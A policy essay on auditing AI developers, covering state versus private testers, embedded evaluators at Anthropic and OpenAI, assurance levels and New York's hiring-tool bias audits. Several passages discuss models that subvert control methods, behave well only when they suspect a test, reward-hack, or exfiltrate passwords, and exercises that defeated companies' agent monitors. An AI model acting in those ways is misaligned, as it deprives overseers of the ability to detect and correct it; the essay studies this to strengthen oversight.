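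They divide each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all of this work. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors. To explain such differences, the paper proposes three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the company's claims are costly to verify or the evidence is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
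2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Where there are many audits and the evidence isn't sensitive, private firms have the advantage.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in model tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, and require sensitive information and access to the model's internals. A testing team might include officials, state-appointed outside experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks that need only the model's outputs. The public body would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

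This mostly agrees with the table for compliance audits, security audits and dangerous-capability tests. The paper says little about the other rows because it leaves out products such as hiring tools and focuses on audits that regulators demand rather than the work of academics and campaigners.

The comparison shows what governments do in other industries, which may not be what works best. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits prevented harm, and they accept that history and politics also shaped the regimes. They also use some crude measures, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and salaries for the rarity of auditors' skills.

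The scores also leave the main question about AI open. Each score is an average of seven factors, such as severity and the sensitivity of evidence, on a scale from 1 to 3. Accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.70 to 2.86, depending on how the industry develops. The software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found make a score near the low end harder to defend for cyberattacks, but they don't determine the score for every other risk.

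### The case for state-run testing

A government tester doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract. It can also use classified information, for instance about existing engineered pathogens. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that private firms struggle to develop tests from classified material on a large scale, and that they cannot access the most sensitive material in some areas of national security.

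The state can also share what it learns with other auditors. Private firms with inside access don't always do so. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal.

However, the need for secrecy justifies less state testing than it might seem to. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods. They also warn that a state institute developing every test itself would spend a lot and do little to help other evaluators grow.

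Governments can share the work with private organizations instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a private company, published a chemical-risk benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the US government's testing centre. Kalkar and colleagues describe a 2026 Connecticut law that lets the state select up to five independent verification organizations for a pilot scheme and have them assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Governments can also keep the test material to themselves. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the standards agency will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train for the test.

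State testers have no commercial interest in a good result, but politicians can put pressure on them. The US testing centre, which the White House has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it.

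A government that owns the tests, hides the results and wants its own country's companies to win could be as poor a judge as the companies. So even where the state runs a test, an outside evaluator with security clearance should be able to repeat it or review the findings.

### How many testers a state would need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff. They counted the US officials who work on audits in other industries, divided each count by the industry's revenue, and applied the ratios to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue. In aviation, about 1,800 staff oversee an industry with about $63 billion in revenue, or 29 for every billion dollars. At that ratio, auditing AI would take about 720 staff.

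| Field | US public staff working on audits | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

These figures are very rough, as Stein and colleagues admit. If AI revenue doubled while the number of frontier developers stayed the same, the method would double its estimate of the staff needed. The accounting figure counts only two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who deal with the board that oversees company auditors. It leaves out the board's own staff.

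A second estimate is based on the labor each test requires. If the risks prove high, Stein and colleagues expect four kinds of test to each take 10 to 100 people one month: expert red teaming, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use the model and studies of its effects on society. That is 40 to 400 person-months per model, so testing ten new models or major updates a year would take roughly 33 to 333 full-time workers. A standard benchmark, by contrast, takes one to three people one week.

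Britain comes closest to this scale. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists more than 100 technical staff, and its 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* calls it the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind. But most frontier developers are in the United States, whose testing centre the Associated Press describes as "tiny". The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside those companies, so Congress would have to pay for a much bigger centre. The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered $100 million a year, which would pay for 250 testers if each cost $400,000, including computing and overheads.

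### One company with three products

Suppose a company called Halden earns $800 million a year in 2028. It has trained a frontier model, which runs its hiring tool and its chatbot for children.

The scheme would require a bias audit of the hiring tool. The auditor finds that women advance at 92% of the rate for men, well above the 80% benchmark. Then an academic sends employers 400 pairs of fictitious applications that are identical except that one applicant in each pair has a two-year career gap. The tool advances 160 of the applicants without a gap and 88 of those with one, a ratio of 55%. People who left work to care for a child or recover from an illness might lose out, but no law required the auditor to check for this. The academic could run the test without data from Halden but needed protection from a lawsuit.

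The chatbot would have a compulsory child-safety audit. An auditor could run 500 scripted conversations about self-harm and check that the chatbot refuses to give dangerous advice and directs the child to an adult. Those scripts wouldn't show whether some children stop seeing their friends after three months of nightly use. To find out, researchers would need data on real use, with safeguards for the children's privacy, and Halden might not volunteer that data. Using the example of an AI tutor, Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator should know about education as well as AI, and that schools, teachers and parents should receive findings they can use.

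Halden's frontier model needs several kinds of check. A private auditor would see whether the company followed its published framework, and a security firm would try to steal the model's weights. Government employees or government-appointed testers would test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a copy used inside the company later sent passwords to an outside server and Halden blamed a faulty setting, a regulator could appoint investigators to read the logs.

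A clean report on a model would not cover a hiring tool or chatbot built on it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, because risks change with the setting. They add that a model may need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

Existing laws would require only some of these audits. Illinois would require the compliance audit, New York City would require employers using the hiring tool to get a bias audit, and California would require a child-safety audit if the chatbot counted as a companion. None of those laws would clearly require Halden to let an outsider test whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

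### Where the division breaks down

Halden would have five compulsory audits and could fairly complain that they overlap. For example, the compliance auditor has to check promises about security that the security firm has just tested. The compliance auditor should be able to rely on that work instead of repeating it.

Some overlaps are harder to remove. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough. But if Halden promises "thorough" tests for biological risks, an auditor can't check the promise without judging what counts as thorough. The Frontier Model Forum says that confirming a developer's results may include rerunning its tests. An auditor who reruns them is also testing the model's capabilities.

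A company might also exploit the boundaries between types of audit, for example by calling a demanding test a benchmark so that a private auditor can do it. Lawmakers could make this harder by assigning tests based on the danger and access they involve, whatever the company calls them.

Required audits could also take people away from voluntary work. Say a country has 60 skilled evaluators, and ten developers each need five of them for half the year. The required audits would take the equivalent of 25 full-time evaluators, about 42% of the total, and open-ended research would probably lose some of its best people. Developers might also cut their spending on outside research, arguing that they already pay for audits. Over time, though, steady fees could fund the training of more evaluators than the field has now. To protect less predictable work, Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of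 a compulsory industry fund for repeat tests and incident response, and another part for open grants to improve methods and training.

Audits can also change category, as when an open-ended discovery becomes a state-run test and later a routine private audit. After the academic's test of Halden's hiring tool, a regulator could add career gaps to the compulsory bias audit. NIST's face recognition tests changed in a similar way after the Gender Shades study. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields learned enough from continued access to write more standardized guidelines, after which private auditors could take over some of the work.

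A legislature that permanently fixed today's division would block that progress. But an agency that can add tests also needs the power to drop them. Otherwise the list of tests will only grow, and auditors may spend most of their time on those that matter least, as Amodei fears.

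## What testers of frontier models need and what companies grant voluntarily

A compliance auditor can do much of the job with documents and interviews, but a tester who wants to know what a frontier model can do, or whether it will try to escape its developer's control, needs access to the model itself. At present the developer decides how much access to give. An audit requirement could take that decision away from the developer. The requirement would matter less if companies already granted enough access, and would achieve little if testers with full access still couldn't get a valid answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices in 2026, so there is now some evidence on both points.

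### What a tester needs

Adan and colleagues summarise the minimum conditions in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluation. Testers must be able to ask the model open-ended questions and should ideally see its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

The version of a frontier model that a tester gets also matters. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, staff may have used earlier versions inside the company for months. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging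 Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

A tester also needs access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 2 of 100 questions about making a virus more infectious when its safeguards are on, and to 70 when they are off. The first result measures the protection the public has today, and the second measures the help available to someone who steals the weights or finds a way around the safeguards. A tester who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

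Rare failures take a lot of computing power to find. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate in that kind of trial is below about 0.3%. A company whose AI agents carry out ten million similar tasks a month could still see as many as 30,000 failures a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

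Short deadlines tend to make a model look less capable than it is, because testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's 2025 complaint about the time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR expected that more effort would have raised the scores.

Testers need access to a company's logs and staff as well as its model. They can't otherwise find out whether the company's monitoring covers all of its internal agents, or what the company did after the last alarm. And unless testers can publish their findings, the public learns only what the company chooses to pass on.

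### Why outputs are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets a tester send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

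A black-box tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a model that behaves well on those may fail on others. Gradients let the tester search for a harmful input step by step instead of guessing. A tester with access to the weights can also retrain the model slightly. If a few dozen examples are enough to bring back a dangerous skill, then safety training had hidden the skill without removing it. Access to the training data lets a tester check whether a model that scores 90% on an exam was trained on the answers, which its outputs alone may not reveal.

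Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, since readers can't otherwise tell how far to trust a good result. Their argument about what black-box tests miss is convincing, but a tester who can see a model's internals can't necessarily interpret them.

Deeper access also makes evaluators a more attractive target for spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model's weights on the company's servers and letting testers work through a restricted interface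 or on the premises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to bring evaluators on site.

A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone white-box access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations, three of which involved no cooperation from the developer. All three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but METR could not interview the developers' staff or read their training logs.

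### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access varies so much that two reports labeled as audits can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to make the difference visible. At the lower levels, the auditor takes more of the company's claims on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; proposed as the starting point for all frontier AI |
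| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

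Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent that its staff use. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the company's list of the others. An AAL-2 auditor might interview engineers and compare the list with internal records. An AAL-3 auditor would look for agents missing from both. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to notice if the company had forged the records.

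Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A conclusion about a model can become misleading within days if the company changes the software around the model. An annual audit could therefore be accurate when the auditor signs it and out of date for most of the following year.

The scale is useful for judging audit laws. Nobody can currently deliver an AAL-4 audit, so a law requiring one now would be impossible to meet. A law that didn't specify how deep audits must go might produce shallower audits than companies already allow.

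### Access before the autumn of 2026

Companies let outsiders test their models long before any US state required an audit. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, released in 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The other twelve reports on METR's list all came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic.

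Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and also received non-public information. The companies approved what METR disclosed. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

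Outsiders have also tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March and another at OpenAI in October, the second with a colleague from Redwood Research. The testers tried to defeat the monitoring systems and found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The companies' decision to arrange these exercises suggests that they wanted more than praise.

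### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to look at training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

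METR had already publicly criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of a model automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR then prepared an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's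 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR next studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. If AI makes each new model arrive sooner, a company has less time to work out how to control it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

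The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth of that score since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
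| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the recent speed-up, perhaps 80%. It offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or rival developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

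Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic as less certain in its private report. The report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

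In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The public wording could therefore have falsely reassured readers about the threshold that was supposed to trigger more caution.

### The missing evidence

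According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers speed up.

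METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

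On November 27 the chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026) replied for the company a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company continued to assess.

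Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a parliamentary committee could perhaps have read the evidence in private. A power to redact evidence is weaker than a veto because the evaluator can still publish an unwelcome conclusion, although that conclusion is easier to dismiss when nobody else can see the evidence for it.

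Anthropic gave METR access without a statute requiring it, but no outsider can make the company show the same evidence to a second team. That is a better argument for a legal requirement than METR's own access is. The Illinois law will let state officials read auditors' reports, but those audits will cover compliance and may never examine the speed of research.

### OpenAI's agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and works in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conversations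 with employees and cooling-off periods for people with conflicts of interest.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors. The team will look at whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

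Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce can say so if those tests are poor. Even a good review would not show the public how the models behave in parts of the company that the tests don't cover.

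Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo said that OpenAI had limited its access during the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. The public learned of the limits while the project was still under way, so Apollo's right to disclose them may be the most useful term in the agreement, although disclosure doesn't give Apollo the access it lacks.

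| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | A team on site, six weeks |
| What they examine | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Subversion by models in training, testing and internal use, within a set scope | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company controls | Some redactions; no veto | The scope, redactions and requests for delay | The scope, redactions and requests for delay |

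### Whether the companies acted freely

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. On this reading, the companies saw a need for outside checks and met it faster than any legislature could have. The law partly supports this reading, since no US statute requires a developer to let evaluators work inside the company, and even the Illinois audit requires much less. The 2023 partnerships also came before most serious attempts to legislate.

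But the deepest access came later, and the timing suggests that outside pressure played a part. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. In September the companies signed the White House commitment to hire external auditors. Congress was then considering bills that would require more. Anthropic mentioned the commitment when it announced METR's arrival, and OpenAI presented its own agreements as a way of keeping it. The incidents may have mattered as much as the politics, since they also frightened people inside the companies.

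A company that grants access under pressure could withdraw it when the pressure ends. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

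Companies can legally revoke METR's access, but so far this has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. It did so in May, October and November, and the company increased its access during that period. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that dependence on a company's resources can make researchers avoid awkward findings even without censorship, and METR's published criticisms can't rule that out. They also involve only one evaluator and one company, which had publicly staked its reputation on giving METR access. OpenAI's treatment of Apollo is a reason not to assume that other companies will behave the same way.

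Voluntary access also varies by company. Google and Meta took part in the pilot early in 2026, and METR says xAI has given it access to its models and free use of them. But METR does not list any of the three as a partner on its reports on individual models. A requirement would benefit the public most at companies like these and at new developers that have no relationship with evaluators.

### Access without a valid test

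Even a tester with full access needs a method that measures the right thing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science on loss of control is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to score well.

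A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo gives this problem, known as evaluation awareness, as another reason why tests of the final checkpoint fall short. Suppose a model behaves well in 990 of 1,000 test scenarios, but its written reasoning shows that it suspected a test in 600 of the 1,000. The tester can't just report a 99% success rate. The other 400 scenarios are more informative, and if all ten failures occurred there, the failure rate among them was 2.5%. Even in those scenarios, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. Access to the model's internal activity and to records of real use could help, but neither yet offers a sure way to tell whether a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed.

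Even a serious effort to measure research speed can leave a lot of doubt. METR had eleven weeks, internal data and interviews to estimate how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up, and the confidence interval for its main estimate still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the historical rate. If a law had required a pause once research reached twice that rate, an honest auditor could not have told a court whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A less careful auditor might have reported 1.9, which would have allowed the company to continue.

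A statute that only requires an outsider to test each model for, say, loss-of-control risk could make this worse. The developer could comply by offering the final checkpoint for a week, and the tester could comply by running a familiar benchmark. The public would then get a reassuring report that left the question of risk unanswered. A better law would guarantee the tester access to earlier versions, records and staff. It would also let the tester report that the evidence was inconclusive, and wouldn't treat that report as a pass.

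Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If a legislature set standards now, it might choose the wrong ones, but without any law each company sets its own.

Legal protection alone helps even less with this kind of work. A safe harbour doesn't provide an internal checkpoint, a training log, the computing power for three million trials, or a method for measuring a model's intentions.

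Research on better methods needs evidence that many people can examine, which neither policy guarantees. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. METR's redacted assessment is an example, because other researchers can't check an inference for mistakes without seeing the evidence behind it. Giving even a few rival teams a limited right to read the evidence under confidentiality would help find errors and improve the next test.

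### What would settle the dispute

The strongest evidence against relying on voluntary access would be a clear refusal to grant it. Apollo's complaint comes close, but OpenAI limited a project without cancelling it, and evaluators will always want to see more. It would be more serious if a company ended an arrangement after a critical report, or turned evaluators away once Congress had lost interest in legislation. Supporters of voluntary access would have a much stronger case if METR published a finding that stopped an Anthropic product launch and was still allowed to work in Anthropic's offices.

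Nobody can count refusals because evaluators and companies rarely publish them. Both could keep a simple record of what the evaluator asked for, what the company provided and how long it took. If ten evaluators each asked six companies for internal checkpoints and got them in 55 of 60 cases, a legal right of access would look less urgent. But if all five refusals came from one company, its refusals would be the reason to pass a law.

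From 2028 researchers could also compare required and voluntary reviews directly, because Illinois auditors and invited evaluators will probably examine some of the same developers. Their tasks will differ, so a fair comparison would have to focus on claims that both check, such as whether a company's monitoring works as described. Researchers could compare how many faults each review found, how many of those the company repaired and how much of the evidence others could read.

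A developer could check whether the tests are valid by training ten models with hidden faults and giving them to several teams with different levels of access. If teams that saw only the outputs found three of the faults and teams that also saw the internals and training records found eight, legislators would know how much the extra access helped. If every team found three, requiring companies to grant more access would do little until the testing methods improved.

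## What required audits and guaranteed researcher access have produced

Two laws on other kinds of AI have already produced results. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly audits and give researchers access to data, so it combines an audit requirement with an enabling measure. Researchers have studied New York's law more, and most of the results are disappointing. Few employers have published an audit, and nobody can tell how many were required to.

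### What New York's auditors calculate

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that advances to the next stage divided by the highest such share for any group.

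Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants for jobs at a bank.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 125 | 55 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 160 | 60 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| Native American women | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.40 |

The auditor also compares the sexes and the races separately. Women advance at 94% of the rate for men, and Black applicants at 84% of the rate for white applicants. Both figures are above the 80% benchmark, and only the combined categories show that Black men fall below it. The city's rules let the auditor leave out the group in the last row because it makes up less than 2% of the data. Its fifteen people are too few to prove much, but leaving them out means the smallest groups may never get a result.

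Many tools give applicants a score without accepting or rejecting anyone. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others. The 80% benchmark, also called the four-fifths rule, comes from federal practice on employment discrimination, where a lower ratio can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that the employer acted illegally. The city's lawmakers hoped that publishing the ratios would lead applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to demand fairer tools.

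### A search for the audits

In late 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues tested whether an applicant could find this information (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers about anything the students had missed.

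Students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5% of the sample, and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The students often clicked through more than a dozen pages without success, and none of the reports contained enough information to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

The 5% figure is not a compliance rate, because outsiders can't tell why an employer has no published audit. The employer might use no automated tools, might believe that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have an audit that it has decided to hide. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", and it meant that they could count the employers that had complied but not the ones that had broken the law.

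The sample has limits too. It came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops. The researchers also expanded the sampling pool with employers already known to have posted audits, which probably raised the 5% figure. The law was also new at the time. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 published reports covering 116 bias audits. These increased the information available to the public, but they are still few for a city with many thousands of employers.

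### Suspiciously good results

The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Some auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that benchmark, and they doubted that New York's employers use unusually fair ones. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they couldn't establish why.

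An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. No federal rule protects employers from lawsuits over figures that a city made them publish, though Wright and colleagues suggest such protection.

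The threat of a federal case may be weaker now. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, complains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against hiring practices that create unfair barriers for some groups, whatever the employer intended. If federal agencies stop bringing these cases, employers have less to fear from publishing a bad ratio. But they also lose one of their few reasons to fix the tool, since the city doesn't require them to.

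### What the auditors had to work with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out poorly but has to be made before the others.

Difficulty getting data was a common complaint. The law makes employers responsible for audits, partly because New York City has little power over vendors based elsewhere. But most employers rent their software from vendors, which hold the records and have no duty to the city. Some vendors resisted sharing data, and confidentiality agreements also made it harder to obtain. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data for a proper audit.

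The auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which data to use. One pointed out that a dishonest auditor could easily get excellent results by picking certain rows from a client's records. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. The rules forbid auditors to guess either, but interviewees said that people in the trade still inferred race from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is, which makes any impact ratio based on that assumption worthless.

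*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly argues that the rules specify what to report but leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Eticas, an audit firm that built software to automate these audits, had trouble with the data requirements, the groups covered and the ratios, according to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in more elaborate ones, but the auditors in the interviews described many of the same problems.

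There was no agreement on who counted as an auditor. Some firms prepared clients for audits, some conducted them, some advised on fixing problems, and some certified audits done by others. A few employers asked another department of their own to do the audit and called it independent. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the result, but nobody accredits auditors or routinely checks their work.

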